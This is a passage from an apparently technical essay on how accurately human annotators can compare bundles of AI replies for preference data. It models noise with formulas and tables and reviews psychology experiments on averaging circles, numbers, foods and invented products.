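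If the noise N has a fixed size, larger random bundles are *easier* to compare, because the typical gap S grows with √n. If the noise equals the typical gap at n = 1, accuracy rises from 75% there to 85% at n = 4, 92% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64. Some errors are of this kind, such as hesitating over the final choice or pressing the wrong button. But when people add up a clip, or fifty replies, fixed noise is probably not the only source of error.

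A fixed β causes problems only when a dataset mixes bundle sizes, because if all bundles are the same size, β can be set to match the noise at that size. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a temperature, which is 1/β, and points out that doubling it has the same effect as halving every difference in value. If an annotator judged a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature would lower that to 75%. If the difference in value between the bundles stays the same, the temperature doubles when the bundles become four times as large under per-item noise, or twice as large under proportional noise.

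### Fixed, random and growing gaps

The assumption that the gap stays the same is a strong one, because how the gap changes with n depends on how the bundles are built. For the random bundles above, the typical gap grows with √n. An experimenter may instead hold the gap fixed at every size to keep the trials comparable. If one side is better on every item, the gap grows in proportion to n.

Take per-item noise with σ = 1, for which random bundles gave the same accuracy at every size. If the experimenter fixes the total gap at 2 points, accuracy is

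$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

which is 92% at n = 1, 76% at n = 4 and 64% at n = 16. Now let every item on one side be better than its counterpart by 1 point. The gap is n points, accuracy is Φ(√(n/2)), and it rises from 84% at n = 2 to 92% at n = 4. The annotator is equally noisy in all three designs.

The next table compares these results with those for proportional noise, again with w = 0.1 and μ = 5. For simplicity, the noise is calculated as if both bundles had average value.

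| Total gap | Per-item noise, n = 1 / 4 / 16 | Proportional noise, n = 1 / 4 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (bundles filled at random, τ = 1) | 75% / 75% / 75% | 85% / 75% / 65% |
| Fixed at 2 points | 92% / 76% / 64% | 99.8% / 76% / 57% |
| Growing by 1 point per item | 76% / 92% / 99.8% | 92% / 92% / 92% |

Whether accuracy falls with bundle size depends on how the gap between the bundles changes as they grow. An experimenter could make the same annotator's accuracy rise, fall or stay the same by choosing how the gap changes.

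Several of the experiments above seem to contradict each other because the gap between the two sides grew with the number of items in some comparisons but not in others. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of patterns, because every pattern came from the same deck and tended to favour the right answer, so the gap tended to grow. Scott and colleagues found that each additional flash lowered rats' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points in trials with the same difference between left and right. When the flashes on both sides increased by the same factor, so that the gap grew too, the same rats' accuracy stayed roughly constant, apart from an improvement at very low numbers.

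In Mabry's displays, the gap between the expected totals also grew with the number of values, because all the values in a display came from either the higher distribution or the lower one. The distributions' means differed by 0.8, and each had a standard deviation of 0.89. Someone who averaged the values perfectly would be right about 67% of the time with one value and 96% with sixteen. People's accuracy improved at first as values were added, then levelled off. Mabry's equation for this adds a fixed amount of noise to the average, which is equivalent to adding noise proportional to the number of values to the total. For numbers arranged in a square and shown for about a quarter of a second, one of its fits implies accuracies of about 63% with one number and 69% with sixteen.

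For bundles of AI replies, the gap depends on why the designer wants a bundle. Bundle questions are most needed in cases like the earlier medical error, which was worth 100 points. If the two models' other replies are equally good, this is a fixed-gap design, so adding prompts adds noise but leaves the gap at 100 points. With per-item noise of 10 points, the annotator picks the right bundle over 99% of the time at n = 5, 84% at n = 50 and 69% at n = 200.

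Suppose model A's replies to randomly chosen prompts are better than model B's by 0.1 points on average, with τ = 1, so that B still wins on many prompts. Over n prompts, A's average lead adds up to 0.1n points, while chance differences between the prompts have a standard deviation of √(2n). These are equal at n = 200. Well below that size, the gap is mostly due to chance and grows roughly as √n, as it does for random bundles, but well above it the gap grows nearly in proportion to n. Under per-item noise, an annotator's accuracy would therefore stay about flat for any bundle a person is likely to read, and would start to climb only when bundles reached hundreds of items.

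The arctangent formula also works less well when failures are rare, because it requires the gap to be roughly normally distributed. Sums of many items of similar importance come close to a normal distribution. But if one prompt in 200 leads to a disastrous failure, most pairs of small bundles differ only slightly and a few differ enormously, so no single S describes both. In that case, it is better to compute accuracy separately for pairs with and without a failure.

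### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Plotting accuracy against n is a poor way to choose between explanations, because several can produce a flat or falling curve. A better measure is the just noticeable difference (the gap that gives 75% accuracy), estimated separately at each bundle size. It is proportional to N and doesn't depend on which gaps the experimenter chose. When n quadruples, the just noticeable difference stays the same under fixed noise, doubles under per-item noise and quadruples under proportional noise.

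When people estimate a total instead of choosing, we can measure the spread of their estimates with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. *The Effect of Viewing Eccentricity on Enumeration* notes that if people detect each element independently, the coefficient should fall as the number of elements grows, with a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. Weber's law predicts a slope of zero. The power of 0.85 that Testolin and McClelland found corresponds to a slope of −0.15.

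Neither measure separates proportional noise from skipped items. An annotator who always looks at four items also has a just noticeable difference that grows almost in proportion to n once n is large. To tell the two apart, the designer has to change the items, which is easy with points. Adding 5 points to every item in both bundles doubles μ and leaves the gap between the bundles unchanged. Under proportional noise, this lowers accuracy at n = 4 from 75% to 65%, while under the other accounts accuracy stays the same. Stretching the values so that τ doubles raises a noisy annotator's accuracy from 75% to 85%. It doesn't change the accuracy of an annotator who skips items, because the items they miss also matter twice as much.

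The table gives accuracy for random bundles, using the same assumed values as above, with an observation that would point to each account.

| Source of error | Accuracy at n = 1 / 4 / 16 / 64 | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 75% / 85% / 92% / 96% | The just noticeable difference is the same at every size |
| Per-item noise (σ = τ) | 75% / 75% / 75% / 75% | The just noticeable difference doubles when n quadruples |
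| Proportional noise (w = 0.1, μ = 5) | 85% / 75% / 65% / 58% | Adding the same amount to every item lowers accuracy |
| Skipped items (k = √n) | 100% / 75% / 67% / 62% | Doubling the spread of values doesn't raise accuracy |

If Herce Castañón and colleagues are right that discordant items create noise of their own, the last test could mislead, because stretching the values might not help even an annotator who reads everything. Repeating the same pair gives a second check. Someone who always reads the first two replies of four and makes no other errors will be right 75% of the time and agree with themselves every time. An annotator with per-item noise and the same accuracy will agree with themselves only two times in three. High agreement is therefore good evidence of a fixed habit, but low agreement could come from either per-item noise or reading a fresh random selection each time.

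A designer can't add 5 points to each reply or double the spread, but can move one conspicuously bad reply around the bundle and see whether the annotator's choice changes. If the bad reply changes the choice in position 2 but not in position 40, the annotator probably isn't reading as far as position 40.

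## Experiments on averaging and adding shapes, numbers and prices

After a brief look at a group of circles, people can estimate their average size, even if they remember little about any one circle. Psychologists call this ensemble perception. Luo and Zhao (2018), in *Capacity limit of ensemble perception of multiple spatially intermixed sets*, cite experiments in which people judged the average size of circles after seeing them for a twentieth of a second, and the average expression of a group of faces after half a second. If annotators could take in fifty replies this way, they could easily compare large bundles.

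People judge averages in these experiments, whereas they compare totals in bundle questions. When both bundles have n items, the one with the higher average also has the higher total, so both tasks have the same correct answer. But an error of 1 point in the average of 16 items is an error of 16 points in their total. When n quadruples, the error in the average falls to a quarter under fixed noise, halves under per-item noise and stays the same under proportional noise. People's estimates of the average can therefore get more precise as groups grow, even while their estimates of the total get less precise.

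### How many items go into an average

To find out how much of a group someone uses, experimenters make the items more varied and see how much worse the person does. Suppose a computer draws the tilts of 16 striped patches from a distribution with a standard deviation of s degrees, and the person estimates the distribution's mean. If they perceive each patch with a random error of σ and average k of the patches, the variance of their estimates is

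$$V = \frac{\sigma^2 + s^2}{k}$$

If V is 1 when all the patches have the same tilt and 10 when s is 6 degrees, then raising s² from 0 to 36 adds 9 to the variance, so k, the person's effective sample, is 36/9, or 4. Someone who perceived each patch as well as this person but used all 16 would have a variance of only 2.5 when s is 6 degrees.

Noise added after the averaging, such as imprecise mouse movements, raises V by the same amount in both conditions and doesn't affect the estimate of k. But if differences among the items create additional noise, as Herce Castañón and colleagues argue, V rises faster with s and the method underestimates k.

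Estimates of k vary widely. *Ensemble perception and focused attention* (Baek and Chong, 2020) lists two studies in which people averaged about three sizes and another in which they averaged nearly 40. The estimate was more than four for facial expressions and as high as 90 for orientations. The kind of feature can't explain the whole spread, because the estimates for size alone range from about three to nearly 40. Baek and Chong also cite a 2018 review by Whitney and Yamanashi Leib, who plotted the estimates from 21 studies and found that people average roughly the square root of the number of items displayed.

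If k is √n, the error in an average shrinks only with the fourth root of n, and the error in a total grows as n to the power of 0.75. Making a bundle four times as large would multiply the error in its total by 2.8, compared with 2 under per-item noise and 4 under proportional noise. An annotator who compares random bundles correctly 75% of the time at n = 4 would be right about 63% of the time at n = 100.

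The square-root rule is a trend across experiments that used different displays and different people. One person's effective sample might not follow it as the number of items grows, so it helps to look at experiments that varied the number of items for the same people.

Kanaya, Hayashi and Whitney (2018), in *Exaggerated groups*, tested how precisely 20 observers could judge the average size of a group of flickering discs. On each trial, the computer picked 14 discs of different sizes and showed 1, 4, 8 or all 14 of them for three seconds. Observers then saw a single test disc and said whether it was larger or smaller than the group's average. Kanaya and colleagues measured precision against the average of all 14 discs, so an observer who used every disc shown should have been more precise with larger groups. Observers were more precise with 4 discs than with 1, but about equally precise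 with 4, 8 and 14. The results were similar when they judged how fast the discs flickered. The researchers conclude that observers effectively used between two and four discs, which is what the square-root rule predicts for groups of 4 to 14.

### Sampling a few items or attending thinly to all of them

Researchers disagree about whether someone with an effective sample of four uses only four items and ignores the rest. This matters to designers of annotation tasks when one reply in a bundle is disastrous. An annotator who skips most of the replies will probably miss it, while one who skims them all will notice it if it is bad enough, but may misjudge how bad it is.

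Baek and Chong think people spread their attention over the whole group. In their model, a fixed amount of attention is shared equally among the items, so every item counts and each contributes less precisely as the group grows. They have several reasons for preferring this to sampling:

- In a number of experiments, people's averages became more precise as the group grew. Robitaille and Harris (2011) found that with the same displays, searching for a particular item got harder as items were added while averaging got easier.
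- Chong and colleagues (2008) showed people a small sample of a display instead of the whole, and their averages got worse. If they had only been using a few items anyway, losing the others should have cost them nothing.
- Oriet and Brand (2013) found that items people were supposed to ignore still influenced their averages.
- Several sampling models fit the data only if k changes with the size of the group. Baek and Chong find it implausible that a person's basic capacity would do that.

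The improvement with group size rules out that people average a fixed number of items picked at random, but they could still be averaging only two well-chosen items. Rosenbaum, Glickman and Usher (2021), in *Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences*, calculated the error of someone who averages only the highest and lowest numbers in a list. Beyond about seven numbers, this error also shrinks as the list gets longer, because the two extremes give a better idea of the middle of the range.

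The experiment by Chong and colleagues is harder for a sampling account to explain, though seeing only part of the display could also make a sampler who picks out the extremes less accurate. If Baek and Chong are right, errors can still grow quickly, because paying less attention to each item offsets some of the benefit of averaging more of them. If it offset all of the benefit, as Alvarez suggests it may, the error in the total would grow in proportion to n. Baek and Chong presumably think the offset is only partial, since they emphasise that averages often improve.

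Memory adds another source of noise. Robinson and Brady (2023), in *A quantitative model of ensemble perception as summed activation in feature space*, propose that each item sets off a spread of activity over the possible colours or shapes, and that people add up these spreads while they are still looking. Memory noise then affects the sum once, instead of each item separately. They used people's memory for single items to predict the same people's errors about averages, without fitting the model to the data on averages. In five experiments, the model did better than alternatives such as one in which people store the items separately and combine them only when asked.

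This is evidence that some of the noise is fixed, which is the kind usually assumed in reward models. An annotator who forms an overall impression while reading would forget some of that impression, but wouldn't lose a separate amount for each reply. Larger bundles aren't necessarily easier to compare, because Robinson and Brady also allow that people may take in each item less well when there are more items.

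### Holding two groups at once

Comparing bundles requires judging two groups, but in most of the experiments above people judged only one. Luo and Zhao measured how many groups people can average at once. They showed 22 students between one and eight groups of circles for one second. Each group had four circles of one colour, and the groups were mixed together on the screen. The students then adjusted a circle to match the average size of one group. On some trials they knew in advance which colour would matter, and on others they found out only after the circles disappeared. If people can average every group at once, they should be just as accurate when they find out late.

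Students who found out late did not make reliably larger errors with one or two groups, but they did with three or more. The limit was still two groups when other students saw the circles for half a second, one and a half seconds or two seconds, so lack of viewing time doesn't seem to be the cause. One possible cause is that people can't remember more than two or three colours well enough to know which average belongs to which colour.

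The limit of two groups is uncertain. Luo and Zhao also analysed their data with a model that separates pure guesses from imprecise answers, which gave a limit of four. They warn that the model assumes guesses are spread evenly over the possible sizes, which may be false here. The limit could also be lower than two, because students who found out late did slightly worse even with two groups. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a larger experiment might have confirmed it.

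Attarha, Moore and Vecera (2014), whose work Baek and Chong cite, compared showing shapes all at once with showing them in succession. They found a fixed capacity for averaging the sizes of shapes in several groups, but no such limit within a single group. If the same were true of replies, an annotator would have more trouble ranking four bundles than comparing two, even if the total number of replies were the same.

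In *Compressed Representations and Attentional Competition in Numeric Integration for Average Estimations* (2025), people watched either one stream of numbers or two competing streams and estimated an average. In the paper's model of how people combine the numbers, the noise was greater with two streams. A different model, in which the competing stream interferes with the one being judged, fit about a third of participants better. A designer who measures an annotator's noise on single bundles will therefore probably underestimate the noise in comparisons. Annotators might avoid some of the added noise by reading the replies in pairs and keeping a running tally.

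### Averaging numbers

Numbers resemble replies more than circles do, because people have to interpret a symbol before they know its value, and in many experiments they see the numbers one after another.

In *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging* (Brezis, Bronfman and Usher, 2015), people watched sequences of 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers and estimated the average. When the numbers appeared at two per second and there was no deadline, 36 participants were least precise with eight numbers, with a typical error of 8.1, compared with 7.4 for four numbers and 7.5 for sixteen.

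Brezis and colleagues explain this by proposing that people tried to calculate with four numbers but relied on an overall impression with sixteen. The response times are consistent with this, since people took 6.6 seconds to answer after four numbers and 4.4 seconds after sixteen. Slower answers were more accurate with four numbers, but not with sixteen. On this explanation, eight numbers are too many to calculate with and too few for random errors in the overall impression to average out.

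To prevent calculation, Brezis and colleagues showed the numbers to a new group of 18 people at ten per second. This time, typical errors fell with each increase in sequence length, from 10.0 to 9.3 to 8.5. Another 18 people saw the numbers at the original speed but had to answer within 2.5 seconds, and their errors fell in much the same way, from 10.5 to 8.5.

So when people couldn't calculate, they estimated averages more accurately for longer sequences. The table shows what the same errors would mean for bundles. The errors in the total are the errors in the average multiplied by n. The accuracies are for comparing two random bundles whose items have a standard deviation of 20, a spread used in a similar experiment below. They are rough, because they treat all of each error as independent noise and assume that judging two bundles adds no more noise.

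| | 4 numbers | 8 numbers | 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two per second, no deadline** | | | |
| Typical error in the average | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Same error in the total | 29 | 65 | 120 |
| Implied accuracy | 80% | 73% | 69% |
| **Ten per second** | | | |
| Typical error in the average | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Same error in the total | 40 | 74 | 136 |
| Implied accuracy | 75% | 71% | 67% |

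In the fast condition, estimates of the average became 15% more precise as bundles grew from 4 to 16 numbers. But the typical gap between the averages of two random bundles halves over the same range, so accuracy falls despite the gain in precision.

When the sequence becomes four times as long, the error in the total grows by a factor of 3.4. The error therefore grows as the length raised to a power of about 0.88. This exponent lies between the 0.5 expected from per-item noise and the 1 expected from proportional noise, and is close to the 0.85 that Testolin and McClelland found for dots. At the slower speed the error grows by a factor of 4.1, about what proportional noise would produce, but partly because people calculated when there were only four numbers.

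Rosenbaum and colleagues found almost the same growth in error with other sequences. They showed sequences of 6 or 12 numbers at four per second, so that few people would try to calculate. In their first experiment, 25 students had a typical error in the average of 8.1 for six numbers and 7.4 for twelve. The error in the total therefore grew by a factor of 1.8 when the length doubled, which again means it grew as the length to a power of just under 0.9. Longer sequences also gave more precise averages in the other three experiments. The four experiments had 100 participants in total.

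These powers may be somewhat too high for real comparisons. Participants answered by placing a marker on a scale, and any error in placing it is about equally large for long and short sequences. Multiplying by n makes this error grow in proportion to n, but someone who picks one of two bundles doesn't place a marker and so doesn't make this error.

Rosenbaum and colleagues also compared models for each person separately. When people only had to estimate the average, most seemed to use all the numbers, and a minority seemed to average the highest and the lowest. When they had to estimate the spread as well, about half seemed to use each method. Those who used all the numbers tended to be more precise.

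Averaging the highest and lowest values works well if values are spread evenly, but poorly if a bundle has one bad reply. Suppose one bundle has 49 replies worth 8 points and one worth 1, and the other has 50 replies worth 7. The first has the higher total, 393 to 350. An annotator who remembers only the best and worst replies will score the first bundle 4.5 and the second 7, and choose the wrong one.

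Digits seem to be harder to average than tilts when all the items appear at once. When the same 18 people saw 4, 8 or 12 items together for 0.3 seconds, they judged the average tilt about equally well at every set size, but judged the average digit best when there were only four. This is what we would expect if people use a roughly fixed number of digits and skip the rest. A sampling model estimated that they used about four digits and seven tilts, though people differed widely.

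In a sequence, by contrast, each number appears alone on the screen, so it is difficult to skip, whereas an annotator with a long page of replies can skip as many as they like. In this respect, the experiments that showed digits together may be a better guide to annotation than those that used sequences, even though 0.3 seconds is very little time to read anything.

People also tend to give later items in a sequence more weight when averaging. In *Abstract Thinking Facilitates Aggregation of Information* (Hadar, Glickman and colleagues, 2021), people averaged eight numbers or eight faces shown at two per second, and in both tasks they gave the last four items more weight than the first four. Brezis and colleagues found a similar bias, strongest with four numbers and weakest with sixteen. Hadar and colleagues also found that people averaged slightly more accurately after answering a series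 of "why" questions, which are supposed to encourage abstract thinking, than after answering "how" questions. This held in all three averaging experiments. In the first, the typical correlation between estimated and true averages was about 0.72 after "why" questions and 0.70 after "how" questions.

### Extra weight for large values

When people compare two sets of numbers, large numbers influence their judgement more than they should. Spitzer, Waschke and Summerfield (2017), in *Selective overweighting of larger magnitudes during noisy numerical comparison*, found this whether participants saw or heard the numbers. Brain recordings showed the same distortion, as activity differed more between neighbouring large numbers than between neighbouring small ones.

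Such a distortion can only cause mistakes for a judge who adds up perfectly, but Spitzer and colleagues show with a simple model that it can help a judge who adds up noisily. In a made-up example, each item is worth a whole number of points from 1 to 6, with each value equally likely. One judge converts each item into an internal signal equal to its value. A second judge squares the values, then scales them down so that the average signal is the same, which gives signals of 0.2, 0.9, 2.1, 3.7, 5.8 and 8.3.

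| Noise added to each signal | Accuracy with undistorted signals | Accuracy with large values exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% |
| Standard deviation of 3 | 66% | 73% |

The second judge's signals for 5 and 6 are 2.5 apart instead of 1, so noise is less likely to hide the difference. The signals for 1 and 2 are closer together, but confusing them does less harm because the judge would give them little weight anyway. Spacing the signals this way helps only if the judge has a limited amount of signal to distribute. A judge who could strengthen every signal would do better to strengthen them all equally.

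Kanaya and colleagues found a related distortion. As the number of discs grew, observers perceived a larger average size and a faster average flicker. In a second experiment, this increase appeared with four discs of very different sizes but not with four identical ones. Kanaya and colleagues conclude that large or fast-flickering discs attract attention and so count for more in the perceived average.

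If two bundles are the same size and equally varied, giving extra weight to larger values raises both impressions by about the same amount and does little harm. If one is more varied, it gets an undeserved advantage. For example, a bundle with items worth 9 and 1 has a total of 10, while a bundle with two items worth 6 has a total of 12. A judge who squares the values before adding them gets 82 for the first bundle and 72 for the second, and so wrongly ranks the first higher.

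Other experiments found the opposite. Participants in all four experiments in *Compressed Representations* underestimated averages, and those in Brezis and colleagues' experiments also gave slightly low estimates. A popular explanation is that people represent numbers on a compressed scale, on which 80 and 90 are closer together than 10 and 20. Oberholzer (2019) points out that on this hypothesis, estimates should be lowest for the most varied sequences. For example, a bundle of items worth 9 and 1 has a higher total than a bundle of two items worth 4.5 each, 10 to 9, but a judge who adds up square roots gets 4 for the first and 4.2 for the second, and so prefers the less varied bundle.

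The two kinds of distortion can't both dominate the same judgement. Which one dominates may depend on the task, since Spitzer and colleagues asked people to compare two sets, while the studies that found compression asked for an estimate. A bundle question is a comparison, so the finding that large values get extra weight is more relevant. But which values count as large depends on how an annotator thinks of the replies. A dangerous medical error would get too little weight if the annotator thinks about each reply's quality, because its value is very low. It would get too much if they think about how much better one reply is than the other, because the error produces the largest difference in the bundle.

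### Adding up a shopping basket

Shoppers' estimates of their grocery bills can be checked against the total at the till. According to The Shape of Code's *cognitive arithmetic*, Benjamin Scheibehenne asked 966 shoppers at a grocery checkout to estimate the total value of their baskets. Hopkin's *Attention Shoppers* describes another study, from the *Journal of Marketing*, in which shoppers underestimated their bills.

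Underestimating totals doesn't by itself make people choose the wrong bundle. The more expensive of two baskets will still seem more expensive as long as people's estimates depend only on the total and rise with it.

Errors in individual prices are more dangerous because they can reverse the order of two baskets. A shopper who ignores the pence would think ten items at £2.90 cost £20 rather than £29, but would correctly total five items at £2 and five at £3 as £25. The shopper would then wrongly judge the first basket to be cheaper. We can't tell from a guess about one basket which kind of error the shopper made, so underestimated bills aren't evidence of how often people would pick the wrong basket. Measuring that would require baskets with similar totals but different individual prices.

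We also can't learn much from basket estimates about how noise grows with basket size unless they include baskets of many sizes. Because shoppers choose their own baskets, someone with 40 items may also differ from someone with four in budget, time pressure and interest in prices.

*The Impact of Numerical Cognition on Economic Judgments* (Seidler, 2025), a dissertation that Scheibehenne supervised, reports laboratory experiments on how people estimate averages. Participants saw sequences of numbers that were all positive, all negative or mixed. Their estimates were too close to zero when all the numbers had the same sign, and too far from zero when the signs were mixed and the true average wasn't zero. Neither how people represent numbers nor how they remember them could explain the difference.

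The mixed sequences resemble an annotator's comparison of two models prompt by prompt, because each model wins on some prompts and loses on others. If annotators make the same error as Seidler's participants, they will exaggerate the leading model's margin, but this won't change which model is ahead. When the average margin is near zero, random noise is a greater danger than this exaggeration.

### From circles to pages of text

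People can't judge the quality of a reply at a glance, because they have to read and understand it first. The visual system processes many circles at the same time, but a reader takes in replies one after another. The high estimates of k, such as 40 sizes or 90 orientations, therefore don't suggest that annotators can absorb 40 or 90 replies. Annotators could, however, average at a glance how long the replies are or how neatly they are laid out. An annotator in a hurry might well compare bundles on that basis, and would then seem fast and consistent without having judged the quality of the replies.

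The number sequences are a better model of reading, but they are much shorter. Sixteen numbers at two per second take eight seconds, while fifty pairs of replies at one minute per pair take 50 minutes. These experiments don't show how much of an overall impression lasts that long. Participants also saw the value of each number directly, whereas annotators have to judge the value of each reply.

Annotators have an advantage over the participants because they can go back to an earlier reply and write things down. Participants who saw four numbers at a moderate speed used the extra time to calculate, and they got more answers exactly right than they did with sixteen. An annotator with a pen could calculate with far more than four, but they would then be scoring the replies one by one and adding up the scores, so the limits on forming an impression of a whole bundle would no longer apply.

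## Experiments on choosing between groups of goods and many-featured products

Someone choosing between two groups of foods has to judge what each item is worth before combining those values, as an annotator does. Experiments with goods therefore resemble annotation more closely than experiments with circles or digits do, although each option in the goods experiments rarely contains more than a handful of items.

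### Two foods or four

One of these experiments closely resembles a bundle question. Ozkan and Zhang (2024), in *Information sources and congruency modulate preference-based decision-making processes*, had 52 people rate pictures of 100 foods online, from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like). They then chose between two groups of foods, with two foods per group in one session and four in another. Each session had 450 choices, and half the participants did the four-food session first. All the foods in a group had the same rating, so a typical choice was between four foods rated 1 and four rated 0. A choice counted as correct if the participant picked the group with the higher rating.

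People chose more slowly and less accurately with four foods than with two. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.006) but varied a lot between people. The test statistic implies that the average drop was only about 0.4 of the standard deviation of individual drops, so perhaps a third of the participants did no worse with four foods. Accuracy fell least for the easiest choices, where it was near its maximum with both two and four foods.

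Accuracy fell when the groups grew from two foods to four, although the choices should have become easier. If one group's foods are all rated 1 and the other's are all rated 0, the summed ratings differ by 2 points with two foods per group and by 4 points with four. The gap doubles while per-item noise grows only by a factor of √2, so someone who was right 80% of the time with two foods should have been right 88% of the time with four. If the noise had also doubled, as it does when it is proportional to the total, accuracy would have stayed at 80%. Because accuracy fell, people's errors, measured against the summed ratings, must have more than doubled.

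Skipping foods doesn't explain this drop in accuracy. Every food in a group had the same rating, so someone who looked at only one food on each side should have done equally well at both sizes. Judging averages instead of totals doesn't explain it either. Averaging divides the gap and the per-item noise by the same number, so it predicts the same improvement as totaling does. Noise added after the averaging would shrink that improvement but couldn't turn it into a loss.

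The coarse ratings are another possible explanation, since people may like one food rated 1 more than another. But these differences partly cancel in a larger group, while the rating gap between the groups doubles, so the ratings should have predicted choices better with four foods than with two.

The time limit is harder to dismiss. Participants had three seconds per choice, and although they missed the deadline on fewer than 1% of trials, they had less time per picture with eight pictures than with four. Ozkan and Zhang say further studies need to check whether the effect holds under other deadlines. Participants also earned nothing extra for accuracy, so they may not have bothered to look at all eight pictures. By the argument above, though, looking at fewer should not have made their choices less accurate.

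People may also have chosen well, with the summed ratings becoming a worse measure of which group they preferred. The instructions asked which "combination" people preferred, and Ozkan and Zhang cite earlier work in which the similarity of the items in a group influenced choices. Two foods form one pair that can go together or clash, and four foods form six. Suppose each pair adds or subtracts a random amount of value. From two foods to four, the standard deviation of this contribution grows by a factor of √6, about 2.4, while the gap in summed ratings only doubles. Choices would then agree less with the ratings even if everyone picked the meal they would enjoy more. If this is the explanation, it matters little to a designer with fifty unrelated prompts, since the replies can't clash.

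### Slower evidence

Ozkan and Zhang also analysed how long people took, using the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices. In this model, evidence builds up noisily from moment to moment until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence moves towards the correct option, and a is the distance between the thresholds. If the evidence starts halfway between them and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

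$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\frac{av}{2}$$

The formula for accuracy is the Bradley–Terry formula, with v as the difference in score and a as the sensitivity β. So in this model, someone who waits for more evidence before choosing has a higher β. When a is 2, lowering v from 1 to 0.8 reduces accuracy from 88% to 83% and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 0.83 seconds.

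Choices with four foods were both slower and less accurate, as a lower drift rate would make them. Settling for less evidence would have made people less accurate but faster, while needing longer to see the pictures or move the mouse would have made them slower but no less accurate. When Ozkan and Zhang fitted the model, they found strong evidence of a lower drift rate with four foods at every difference in rating, but no strong evidence of a change in the thresholds or in the time for seeing and clicking. Fits of this model hold the noise constant, so the drift rate is effectively a ratio of signal to noise, and perfect adding with per-item noise should have raised it by about 40%.

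Ozkan and Zhang suggest that attention is the cause. They simulated a model in which each pair of foods, one from each side, contributes its difference in value multiplied by an attention weight. Four pairs contribute less in total than two pairs only if the weight on each is less than half as large. If people share a fixed amount of attention equally, as in Baek and Chong's account of averaging, doubling the number of pairs exactly halves the weight and the drift rate doesn't change. The attention explanation therefore also requires some attention to be lost, perhaps while the eyes move between pictures. The simulations show that such a loss would produce the observed pattern, but not that it occurred.

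People were about equally accurate with liked and disliked foods, though they chose faster between liked ones. This is weak evidence against proportional noise if people measure a food's value upwards from "strongly dislike", because the noise should then have made liked foods harder to compare. If they measure from neutral, liked and disliked foods are equally far from zero, so the result doesn't test for proportional noise.

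### One food on the wrong side

In a second experiment, Ozkan and Zhang had another 52 people choose between groups of four foods, with no time limit. On half the trials, one food from each group was swapped into the other. The better group might then have three foods rated 1 and one rated 0, and the other group three rated 0 and one rated 1. Swapping made people slower and much less accurate.

The result doesn't show that people added up the foods, because comparing only one row would lower accuracy about as much. The swap halves the gap from 4 points to 2, so someone who adds with some error on each item, and is right 90% of the time without a swap, would be right 74% of the time with one. Someone equally accurate without a swap who compares only one row of foods, chosen at random, would compare the swapped row a quarter of the time and be right 70% of the time overall.

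Ozkan and Zhang think the conflict between items, which annotators will encounter constantly, may have distracted people in addition to shrinking the gap. One could test this by comparing accuracy on swapped groups whose ratings differ by 2 with accuracy on unswapped groups whose ratings differ by 1. Both have a summed gap of 4 points, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from something other than the gap, such as the conflict.

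### Products whose value the experimenters set

With foods, one can always ask whether the chooser or the ratings were wrong. Lunn, Bohacek and McGowan, in *The Surplus Identification Task and Limits to Multi-Attribute Consumer Choice*, avoided this by inventing a product, a golden egg drawn on a screen, and deciding themselves what each egg was worth. Up to four visible features determined its value: its size, the fineness of its texture, the roundness of a marking and the angle of a cross. The value in euros was

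$$\text{value} = 300 + \beta_1(A_1 - \bar{A}_1) + \dots + \beta_m(A_m - \bar{A}_m)$$

where A is the amount of a feature in this egg, Ā is its average amount, and each β (not the sensitivity used elsewhere) converts one feature into euros. Value is additive by construction, so the features can stand in for the items of a bundle.

Thirty-six people took part in the experiment. On each trial, they saw an egg with a price and said whether the egg was worth more or less. The computer beeped if they were wrong and then showed the true value. They first saw 36 examples and completed 96 practice trials, then worked at their own speed. Everyone received €20, and the most accurate tenth also won a €50 voucher.

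The table shows the just noticeable difference between value and price, calculated from the slopes that Lunn and colleagues fitted. Their own figures are about 65% higher because they use a threshold of 86% correct instead of the 75% used here. The last column shows what the just noticeable difference would be if each feature added independent noise equal to the noise with one feature.

| Features that mattered | Difference needed, as a share of the price range | Difference needed | With independent noise per feature |
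|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | €30 | €30 |
| 2 | 22% | €52 | €42 |
| 3 | 29% | €70 | €52 |
| 4 | 40% | €97 | €59 |

The just noticeable difference grew by a factor of 3.3 from one feature to four, or as the number of features to the power of about 0.85. Testolin and McClelland found the same power for dots, and the power for fast sequences of digits was close, at 0.88. Agreement to two decimals is partly luck, but similar results from three such different tasks make it more believable that the error in combining items grows somewhat more slowly than the number of items.

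People lose most of their precision when they convert what they see into money. They could distinguish about 26 levels of each feature when they saw two eggs side by side, but only about seven levels of value when they judged one feature against a price (Lunn and Somerville, 2021, *Consumers’ ability to identify a surplus when returns to attributes are nonlinear*). Poor eyesight therefore can't explain the imprecision. Products with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a feature adds less value, were no harder to judge, though Lunn and Somerville had expected them to be. But precision fell sharply when more of a feature was good up to a point and bad beyond it, as is often true of length in a chatbot's reply.

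People also made systematic errors with the eggs. They undervalued eggs near the bottom of the price range and overvalued those near the top, most strongly when there was only one feature. Features that had no effect on the price in the current round still influenced their judgments, and they gave extra weight to the feature they had learned first. They undervalued eggs that were very good on one feature and poor on another, and judged them less precisely. The loss of precision fits Herce Castañón and colleagues' argument that inconsistency between items creates noise of its own. It is a problem for bundle questions about rare failures, since a bundle with many good replies and one dangerous one is extremely uneven.

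### Practice, effort and agreement among features

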